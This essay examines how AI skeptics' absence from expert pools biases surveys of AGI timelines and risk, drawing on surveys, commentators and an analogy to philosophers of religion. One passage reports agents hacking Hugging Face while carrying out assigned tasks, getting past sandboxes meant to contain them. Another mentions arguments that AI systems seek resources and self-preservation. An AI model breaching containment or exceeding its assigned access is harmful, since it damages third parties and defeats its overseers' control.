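# Where AI skeptics go, and how their absence affects AI forecasts

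## What AI skeptics doubt, and when one counts as missing

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence come from people who work on it. Researchers, company executives and staff at safety organizations estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. AI skeptics doubt some part of these forecasts. Some do AI research anyway, while others went into linguistics or economics, or left the subject. If doubt kept many skeptics out of the groups whose opinions get counted, experts will appear to agree more than informed people do. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because people's beliefs affect whether they are in the group being measured.

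The size of the effect for AI depends a good deal on how one defines a skeptic and when a skeptic counts as missing.

### Three doubts that come apart

A timeline skeptic doubts that AGI will arrive within about two decades. A risk skeptic thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whenever AGI arrives. An impact skeptic expects even very capable AI to have modest economic effects. People often hold more than one of these doubts, since a distant technology can seem harmless, but none implies another. Someone can expect AGI in 2070 and still fear it, for instance because making it safe might take even longer.

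Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind current AI, is clearly a risk skeptic. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, by the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026), quotes him as not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes his older argument that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into machines. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replies that such drives can emerge without being built in, because resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. Their main disagreement is about whether machines would develop these drives, and it doesn't depend on a date.

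LeCun takes the same view of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were badly designed. This arguably concedes something to the other side, which had predicted that systems would do harmful things while carrying out an assigned task. His confidence depends on engineers building better sandboxes.

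Whether LeCun is also a timeline skeptic is less clear than his reputation suggests. Speaking at Brown University (2026) in April, he called the industry's bet that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, a report of a February speech, he puts AGI "years away" and objects to the term itself because he thinks human intelligence is specialized too. But "years" need not mean more than twenty, and AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, is trying to build human-level AI. Its "world models" learn to predict the consequences of actions, and in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) he hopes they will go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year. He doubts that large language models will get there,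 and a pollster who asked him only for a date could miss that doubt.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is the usual example of an impact skeptic. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, he expects AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, a "guesstimate" based on the share of work AI could do and the share firms will hand over to it. Inc. Russia adds that he has kept this two-year-old forecast, even though models have improved faster than he expected, because few AI products are easy for firms to adopt.

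Acemoglu expects AI to add little to growth, but he also warns that unemployment could triple within ten years if nobody acts, according to Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*. In Dünya's *Nobel ödüllü Daron Acemoğlu'ndan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he says that large productivity gains would require systems close to AGI, which today's language models are not. So he may not be an impact skeptic in the strict sense. He seems to expect modest effects because he doubts that very capable AI is near, and his forecast would presumably change if it arrived.

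Of these well-known figures, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan comes closest to being a timeline skeptic, but he rejects the word. "We're not AI skeptics," he told machine learning researchers in Seoul, in a keynote he published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He and Sayash Kapoor called the newsletter AI Snake Oil until September 2025, which probably encouraged people to see them as skeptics. They had set out their view that April in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

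The keynote divides the spread of AI into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganization of work around the technology. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades, and cites the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little, and it took 40 years to work out that electricity let them lay out the whole building differently. He makes an exception for a break in the trend, such as recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. None of these claims gives a date for AGI. Narayanan also isn't a risk skeptic of LeCun's sort. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he counts existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

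Three famous examples prove only that the combinations are possible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides something closer to a count. It surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, who rated separate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

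| Statement | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

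People in industry were less likely than academics to call AGI too distant and more likely to call the risks overstated, as we would expect if doubt about timelines and doubt about risks were separate. But they made up only about a sixth of the sample, and the gap could be chance. The overlap between two of the answers is firmer evidence. If 43% think the risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must think both, assuming everyone rated both statements. Many of those who call the risks overstated evidently hold a milder view than LeCun's. His doubt about current methods is common, though, since barely a quarter of the sample agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI.

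### A typology written by an opponent

Field grouped his statements using a paper by Yampolskiy, an early attempt to classify AI risk skeptics that also argues against them. Yampolskiy sorts the skeptics by why he thinks they are mistaken. His categories include people with no training in AI safety and "wrong experts", meaning accomplished AI researchers whose expertise lies in another area, such as computer vision. They also include professional debunkers, commentators who have not read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the arguments, and people whose salaries depend on AI going ahead.

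The same paper sorts objections into six groups: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. Doubts about timelines ("too far") fall mostly under priorities, and most doubts about risk ("we can always just turn it off") fall under technical. Doubts about economic impact have no separate group, which is reasonable because the paper is about the dangers of AI.

Yampolskiy's list of objections is useful, and he calls the people who raise them very smart and ethical. He accepts "skepticism" as the fair word for doubts about superintelligence, since nobody can yet test such a system, and keeps "denial" for those who dismiss even the risks of existing AI. But he models his definitions on the language of climate change denial, and he writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. (According to Field, he puts the chance of an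 AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%.) His typology has no category for someone who has read and understood the arguments but found them weak.

If a pollster counting AI doubters accepted the category of "wrong experts", they would leave most AI researchers off the list, ask the safety researchers, and find the consensus that Yampolskiy says exists. Safety researchers also have a conflict of interest like the one he sees in AI developers, because their funding depends on the danger being real. LeCun explains his opponents in a similar way, telling Forlini that adherents of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia".

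Field's results do give Yampolskiy some support. Respondents were less likely to call the risks overstated if they knew the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the idea that AI systems would seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation also doesn't show whether reading about the risks makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

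### When a skeptic counts as missing

A missing skeptic is a doubter who would count as an AI expert if their doubt had not kept them out of the group a pollster surveys. The person must hold the doubt now, and the doubt must be the reason for their absence.

A linguist who thinks language models understand nothing, and who never considered working on AI, does not count as missing, because she would be absent even if she were an enthusiast. She would count as missing if she had turned down a post in computational linguistics because she thought the whole approach hopeless.

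A doctoral student who quits an AI program is harder to classify. He counts as missing if he quit because he decided that the field's promises were empty, and if he would otherwise have gone on to publish. He doesn't count if he quit over money or a bad supervisor, even if he now tells everyone that AI is overhyped. In practice people leave for several reasons at once, and nobody can observe the careers they would have had, so any number for missing skeptics is an estimate.

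A machine learning professor counts as a missing skeptic if she deletes only the survey invitations about AGI because she finds the question silly, even if she works alongside people who answered. If she deletes every survey invitation, the sample still loses her, but she isn't a missing skeptic because her habit has nothing to do with her views.

Skeptics who have changed their minds are not missing from a survey, because a survey measures what people believe when they answer it. Counting them as skeptics would record opinions they no longer hold. Whether evidence or just the company they kept changed their minds is a separate question about how good their present opinions are.

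Some doubters go unrecorded because nobody asked them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. A reader who collects predictions from the books will therefore find only the five earliest, whose median is in the 2020s, while the median for all ten writers is 2050. Asking all ten directly would solve the problem, which is a fair argument for surveys, whatever their other faults.

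A skeptic can only be missing from a particular group. Narayanan does not work at a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable models, so a poll of lab staff would not include him. He is clearly present in university AI research, though, and he and 22 others wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which put monthly forecasting questions to 339 experts. Acemoglu would not appear in a survey of machine learning authors, but because he is an economist, not because of his doubts. LeCun qualifies as an AI expert under almost any definition. The famous skeptics are therefore poor examples of missing ones. Few people are likely to have heard of someone whose doubt ended their AI career early.

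### Who is on the list, and who answers

Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people whom the researchers could invite. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited people who had published in top-tier AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered in October 2023. That frame excludes the student who quit before publishing. Murphy and colleagues instead sought prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including economists, policy specialists, computer scientists and company staff. Their frame includes Acemoglu's profession, economics, but still excludes the student.

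Surveys can also suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people on the list who don't reply differ from those who do. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten answered. He says that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, and skeptics less likely. Among respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. If non-respondents held that view at the same rate, the figure for everyone invited would also be 43%. If 60% of non-respondents held it, the figure would be about 58%, and the replies alone can't show which is right.

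The standard correction is reweighting, which counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the frame on known traits. Suppose half of those invited are professors, but only a quarter of the replies come from professors. Counting each professor's answer twice and everyone else's at two-thirds restores the balance. This works if the professors who replied think like those who didn't. It helps much less if a professor stayed silent because of her doubts, since the researchers know her seniority but not her opinion. It does nothing to account for people who were never in the frame.

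*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the limits of expert surveys, along with framing effects (answers that shift with the wording) and anchoring (answers that drift toward a number the respondent has just seen). Better questions can reduce framing and anchoring, but they can't supply the answers of people who didn't take the survey.

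How much the absence of skeptics matters depends on how forecasters reach their numbers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view of AI timelines as a mixture of knowledge about AI and somewhat independent things, such as general optimism and an understanding of technological history. People who start out optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. When they answer a survey about timelines from personal judgment, their answers reflect both their optimism and their knowledge, and readers can't separate the two.

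A forecaster who uses an explicit method writes down the inputs and the steps. A believer and a doubter who accept the same inputs will get the same result, and anyone who thinks Acemoglu assumes firms will adopt AI too slowly can substitute a faster rate and recalculate. Selection can still affect forecasts through the choice of method. One of Field's respondents rejected trend extrapolation entirely, and someone with that view is unlikely to publish a trend forecast. But the assumption is written down, so people who never joined the field can challenge it.

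## How absent doubters change what experts appear to believe

Few published AGI forecasts spell out their assumptions like that. AI Impacts, a project that collects and studies AI forecasts, thinks most of them rest heavily on personal judgment. If so, the optimism that draws people into AI will also show up in their forecasts. And if most of the forecasts on record come from people who went into AI, the record will put AGI earlier than randomly chosen people would if they became equally well informed.

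Besides knowledge of AI, AI Impacts names two influences, general optimism and technological history. General optimism is irrelevant to when AGI will arrive, but technological history might be quite relevant. If students go into AI because they have correctly noticed how fast earlier technologies improved, the field will fill with good forecasters, and its early forecasts will be a reason to expect AGI early. So the argument holds only if the field attracts people whose optimism is unrelated to the truth. AI Impacts presumably has such people in mind, but it doesn't distinguish them from people who are optimistic for good reasons.

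AI Impacts has no direct evidence about who enters the field. It writes that optimists "seem" more likely to go into AI, and that AI researchers "presumably" specialize in AGI more often if they think human-level AI is feasible soon. The claim about AGI specialists is easier to believe. Someone can study machine learning because they like mathematics or want a well-paid job, without any opinion on AGI. It's harder to imagine someone building a career on AGI while thinking it is a century away. AI Impacts therefore expects a stronger bias among AGI researchers than among AI researchers in general.

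As AI Impacts points out, sorting people into fields by their optimism biases forecasts when some groups supply more of them than others. A poll of everybody would get the same answer however people were sorted. In practice, some groups do supply more forecasts. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers. Of 41 individual predictions made since 2000, AI and AGI researchers made 29, futurists made six, and everyone else made six.

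### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people are equally knowledgeable about AI, and 300 of them expect AGI within 20 years. Suppose also that 30% of these believers go into AI research, compared with 5% of the 700 doubters.

| | Believers | Doubters | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| People in the field | 90 | 35 | 72% |
| People outside it | 210 | 665 | 24% |

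In a survey of the field, 72% of experts would say they expect AGI within 20 years, although only 30% of equally informed people do. This gap could arise even if nobody in the field reasoned badly.

People outside the field also give a slightly distorted picture, because some believers have left to do AI research. But outsiders are off by only 6 percentage points, compared with 42 for the field, because there are seven times as many of them as there are people in the field. AI Impacts similarly argues that most of the bias should be in the small group that people select themselves into, and little in the large group that remains.

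Another 55 doubters would split the field evenly, with 90 people on each side. But the field would match the whole population only if doubters entered at the same 30% rate as believers. It would then have 210 doubters, 175 more than it has now. Those 175 are the missing skeptics, if doubt kept them out.

Doubt may not have kept anyone out of the field. Perhaps 5% is the rate at which people go into AI for ordinary reasons, and believers enter at 30% because the prospect of AGI attracts them. In that case the field has 75 extra believers rather than 175 missing doubters. The survey result is 72% either way. A pollster could correct it without knowing which explanation is right, because the correction depends only on the ratio between the two entry rates, which is six to one. Counting each doubter in the field six times turns 35 into 210, and 90 believers against 210 doubters brings the share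 of believers back to 30%.

A real pollster would have to guess how much more likely believers are than doubters to enter the field, and the estimate depends heavily on that guess. If 72% of the field were believers and believers were only twice as likely to enter, 56% of informed people would be believers. That share would be 46% if believers were three times as likely to enter, and about 20% if they were ten times as likely. The effect compounds when people specialize further. If believers in the field were again six times as likely as doubters to choose AGI as their specialty, about 94% of AGI researchers would be believers.

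The poll's result also depends on what share of the answers come from the field. If that share were one in eight, as it is among the 1,000, the poll would give the correct 30%. If it were 80%, the poll would give 62%.

These corrections estimate what informed people think, and informed people may be wrong. If AGI arrives in 15 years, the field's 72% will have been closer to the truth than the 30%, and a pollster who corrected the figure will have made it less accurate. That would be luck, because the example assumes that people in the field know no more than anyone else. In reality they probably do know more, which is the main difficulty with the evidence AI Impacts offers.

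### Predicted dates by group

The evidence comes from a collection of public predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how the project cleaned it up. The project removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, and added a few that it knew of, which took the total from 95 to 65. It then sorted the forecasters by their apparent line of work and turned each statement into a year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians:

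| Group | People | Median predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The order of the groups' forecasts fits the selection argument. AGI researchers expected human-level AI to arrive 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did, and people with no professional stake in the subject expected it last. The most optimistic AGI researchers and the most optimistic other AI researchers were about five years apart, while the least optimistic in each group were at least sixty years apart. From these differences, AI Impacts estimates a bias of roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It concludes that predictions taken together are probably too early "by roughly decades".

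The median for "others" is unreliable because it comes from only six people. It lies between the third and fourth predictions, so reinterpreting one statement could move it a long way. When AI Impacts compares these statements with surveys, it gives the median for others as 2062 instead of 2101, without explaining the difference. Using 2062 reduces the gap between AI researchers and others from 50 years to 11.

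The coding also adds noise, because someone who expects AI in 2030 but is asked whether it will exist in 2060, and says yes, is recorded as predicting 2060. The recorded years are therefore upper limits, and some people look pessimistic because of the question they answered. The forecasters also made their statements over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers tended to speak earlier. If they did, part of the 18-year gap would disappear, since "30 years from now" means 2032 when said in 2002 and 2042 when said in 2012.

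Some of the gap might also come from who chooses to make a public prediction at all. AI Impacts found that surveys gave median dates about a decade later than voluntary statements from similar groups, as one would expect if people with exciting views are keener to publicize them. But the difference between the two kinds of researcher persists when someone goes and asks them. In interviews by Alexander Kruel, the median was 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers, an even wider gap than in the statements. (The interviews aren't fully independent evidence, because AI Impacts counts them among the statements too.)

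However, a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, got fairly similar answers from people in computer science and people in other parts of academia. AI Impacts mentions this result but says it has not examined it in detail. All these predictions are also old by AI standards, and recent surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to what the field believes now.

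Even if the gaps are real, selection may not explain them. AI Impacts concedes that it is hard to rule out expertise as the cause. AGI researchers may have expected AGI sooner because they knew something other people didn't. AI Impacts also lists biases that could develop after people join the field, including wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Recruiting the absent doubters wouldn't necessarily remove these biases, since the recruits might develop them too. The data count against one form of wishful thinking, in which forecasters choose dates they could hope to live to see. Older people should then have given shorter timelines, but age and predicted time to AI were almost entirely uncorrelated.

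AI Impacts argues that the gaps set an upper limit on the selection effect, because several other factors could widen them and few would narrow them. That conclusion seems premature, since AI Impacts also says that expertise could either widen or narrow the gaps. Working on AI might make people more aware of the obstacles. If that awareness moved AGI researchers' dates ten years later relative to those of other AI researchers, selection would have to account for 28 years to leave a gap of 18.

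The same survey result can come from selection or from learning. Suppose belief has no effect on who enters the field, and 120 of the 1,000 people join, 36 believers and 84 doubters. If 50 of the doubters then change their minds because of what they learn on the job, 86 of the 120 are believers, which is again 72%. A pollster who counted each remaining doubter six times would erase the effect of what those 50 people learned. Telling the two cases apart requires asking the experts what they believed before they joined and what changed their minds.

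### What philosophers of religion believed before they specialized

People who distrust polls of AI safety researchers sometimes compare the researchers to philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God although most other philosophers do not. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) lists three earlier surveys in which about 60 to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, against 12 to 24% of other philosophers. The percentages in the largest survey, of 931 philosophers, imply that roughly a quarter of the theists specialized in philosophy of religion, compared with fewer than 2% of the other respondents. If nobody had changed their mind about God, theists would have been about fifteen times as likely as the others to choose the subject.

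De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had specialized in the field and how their beliefs had changed. Of the 139 who answered all or nearly all of her questions, 61% were theists, nearly all of them Christians. About 44% said that a religious upbringing, identity or experience had drawn them to the field, and only 7% mentioned a wish to defend or spread their views. Most seem to have entered the field because the questions mattered to them, and a person who thinks religion is false may find the same questions dull.

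Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way. These changes made the group slightly less religious. Only 11 of the 85 current theists had once been atheists or agnostics. This is good evidence that theists are in the majority mainly because believers chose the subject, and that few people came to believe in God because of the arguments they met there.

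The study has a selection problem of its own, because De Cruz recruited participants through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. It also depends on people's memories of why they changed their minds. A philosopher who lost her faith while studying arguments for God, and then moved to another specialty, would not appear in it. Departures like hers would help keep the field religious and hide some of the arguments' effect.

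*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, a blog post by someone defending a philosopher of religion, interprets the same pattern in the opposite way. It argues that specialists are the relevant experts because most philosophers have never studied the arguments for God's existence in depth. It grants that believers may be more likely to specialize in philosophy of religion, but suggests that philosophy as a whole attracts atheists because students with strong religious beliefs find it inhospitable.

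 The author came to theism by studying those arguments, so such conversions do happen, even if De Cruz found few of them.

The post also claims that if selection explains the specialists' theism, nobody can take the views of the wider profession at face value either. But the specialty is too small for sorting into it to change the share of theists among other philosophers much. In the survey of 931 philosophers, adding the philosophers of religion to the rest raises that share from about 12% to about 15%. The post's claim therefore depends on a separate one about who takes up philosophy in the first place, for which it gives no figures. Still, the worry also applies to AI. Anyone who uses outsiders as a baseline for AI researchers is assuming that the outsiders aren't a selected group themselves, and in some fields they may well lean the opposite way.

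The comparison fits the AI safety community better than AI research as a whole, where Field found plenty of doubt. It is imperfect even for safety researchers, because many philosophers of religion grew up with their belief, while few people are raised to expect AGI. A larger share of safety researchers may therefore have joined because an argument convinced them. There could still be a selection effect, since people who found the same argument weak would have had no reason to join. AI researchers also get new evidence every few months, unlike philosophers weighing arguments for God. Someone who expected language models to stall has had several chances to change their mind.

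So a large majority of people in a field can hold a view even if few of them were persuaded of it by studying the subject. Asking AI safety researchers De Cruz's questions about motives and changes of belief could help show whether this is true of their field.

### Arguments that nobody wrote down

Even if a survey counted the absent doubters, it would still lack the arguments they might have made. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that believers worked out the case for AI risk at length while the rebuttals went unwritten. One would expect this even if both sides were equally clever, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has an excellent reason to spend years on the argument, while someone who thinks the idea is silly will usually work on something else.

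The writing about AGI can therefore be more one-sided than the people in the field are. In the example, the field has 35 doubters to 90 believers, but if most of the doubters work on computer vision and never mention AGI, believers will write nearly everything a newcomer reads about it. Reweighting doesn't correct this. The example assumed that all 1,000 people were equally informed, and if they all got their information from the same lopsided literature, even the 30% may be too high.

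This also suggests another interpretation of Field's finding that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated. Reading about AI risk may well make people worry, but if believers wrote most of the material, it might do so even where good rebuttals could be written.

One commenter on Sempere's argument replied that anyone can find both sides' arguments with some effort. Yampolskiy's paper partly supports this, since he opposes the skeptics and still collected enough of their objections to fill six groups. But a list of objections is not a developed case. Believers have answered "We can always just turn it off," for example, and somebody developing that objection would have to work out whether the answers succeed. Readers who don't make the effort to find both sides will also see mostly one, and they probably outnumber those who do.

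Philosophers of religion face a similar complaint. De Cruz cites the philosopher Michael Levine, who thinks his colleagues accept slipshod answers to the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering) because they are already convinced that God exists. One of her respondents, an atheist graduate student, said that work in the field tends to be weaker than work in metaphysics, which leaves "more obvious things to say in the debates". If the student is right, rebuttals went unwritten because the field lacked opponents to write them. But she also gave this as one of her reasons for joining the field. Neglected rebuttals give critics an opportunity, which Narayanan and Kapoor have arguably taken in AI.

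The arguments most likely to go missing may be those without well-known advocates. Atheists made up 18% of De Cruz's sample, so atheism has defenders inside the field. But she notes that philosophers rarely discuss pantheism, which identifies God with the universe, or deism, in which a creator does not intervene, because nearly everyone around them is either a Christian or a naturalist. In AI, LeCun and Acemoglu repeat their doubts to reporters, so people are unlikely to overlook them.

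It is hard to say how much a reader should discount the case for AI risk on these grounds. Having only believers as authors doesn't make a sound argument worse. The number of arguments on each side is much weaker evidence, since believers would have written more of them whether or not they were right. A long argument also deserves less confidence if no capable critic has gone through its steps. But some rebuttals may be missing because there are no good ones. One way to find out would be to pay skilled people to write the best case they can against AI risk. If they mostly produced objections already in print, that would favor the commenter over Sempere.

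## Which AI communities have few doubters and which have many

Doubt about AGI is common among university AI researchers and rare among the leaders of AI safety organizations. The size of the difference is harder to determine because pollsters asked the groups different questions and most of the people they invited didn't reply.

### University researchers and scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in 2025 as part of a panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

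Those answers show clear doubt about one method, but the panel didn't ask when AGI will arrive or whether it ever will. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible should answer "very unlikely", and so should someone who thinks it needs one new idea that a lab will find in 2029. The panel also didn't ask about danger or economic effects, so the 76% could include all three kinds of skeptic and many people who are none of them.

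A poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers of 103 researchers who had published on AI. About 52% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the sample must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The percentages are rough because the sample is small. The poll also defines AGI more loosely than some do, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

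The AAAI result is therefore good evidence that university researchers disagree with the labs' bet on scale, which fits what Field found about existing paradigms. It's much weaker evidence that these researchers are timeline skeptics.

### What published authors expect

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. They defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years. The team fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047.

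The team asked another randomly chosen group of authors about occupations instead of tasks. On average, they predicted a 50% chance that by 2116 machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The questions were assigned at random, so both groups should contain about the same share of doubters, and the 69-year gap must come from the questions. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. Before giving a date, respondents who got the occupations question had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to master. That may have drawn their attention to the hard cases. The team also told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The word "task"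 may also bring to mind something narrow and well specified, unlike much of a surgeon's job.

The format of the question also changed the forecasts. Authors who gave a year for each fixed probability put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each fixed year put it 34 years away. If the cutoff for timeline skepticism is two decades, the same population counts as skeptical only in the second format. The 17-year difference is about as large as the one AI Impacts once found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

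The averaging hides authors who think machines will never do every task. A fitted curve of this type always rises to 100% eventually, so they enter the average as people who expect it very late. However, both definitions are stricter than AGI as defined here, because they cover all work, including physical work, and require machines to be cheaper. Authors would presumably give an earlier date for machines that match people at most cognitive work.

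The current figures come from a later wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers wrote to 19,874 authors from six leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies, and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
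| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were faster | 39% | 34% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were slower | 35% | 34% |

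The forecast date for all tasks is now less than two decades away, so authors as a group are no longer timeline skeptics on that question, though they still are, by a wide margin, on the question about occupations.

The median risk doubled, but opinions changed less than that suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in each wave, about 47% of authors gave a chance of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so a change in who replied could account for a shift that small, although there is no evidence that it did.

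Whether these authors count as risk skeptics also depends on the question asked. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% of authors put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Portfolio also cites a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about another risk, such as deepfakes.

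Authors at computational linguistics conferences seem to have been more doubtful. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues describe, 64% of respondents disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 5% of the people on the survey's list answered, and the survey took place before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT.

### Who refused the authors' survey

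Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

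Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair, but the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. The question that included it, about extremely bad outcomes, had a mean answer of 9%. The mean was higher, about 16%, for the most general of the direct questions about extinction, none of which included the assumption.

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work, so she isn't a missing skeptic. Dietterich comes much closer to being one. Mitchell suspected that busy senior people reply less often, leaving the survey with more junior ones. This may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely authors thought an extremely bad outcome was. Mitchell also complained that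 AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from AI ethics conferences, so they are absent even if they would have been willing to take part.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and the team offered payment to give people without strong opinions a reason to reply. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, or roughly 3% of everyone invited. If many doubters refused, most must have done so before opening the survey, perhaps because they remembered an earlier one.

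Grace also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average invitee and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply. They expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher estimates of the risks, so their absence makes the field look more doubtful than it is. In 2022 she had sent the invitation under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which might have put doubters off. Response rates barely differed, though she warns that this wasn't a careful experiment.

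Her best argument is that people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. They are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm, so enthusiasts from the AI safety community can't be responsible for the 5%.

This rules out an excess of keen believers much better than it rules out a shortage of keen doubters. Dietterich knows the subject well and stayed away because of his views on it, so we can't infer what he would have said from the answers of people who have hardly considered AI risk.

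In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as support for slowing AI down, or attention shifting from "systemic problems" to long-term risks. Grace says such views might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even this is unlikely.

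Suppose 10% of non-respondents in 2023 didn't reply because of their opinions, and all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. They would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share of all invited authors giving a chance of 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

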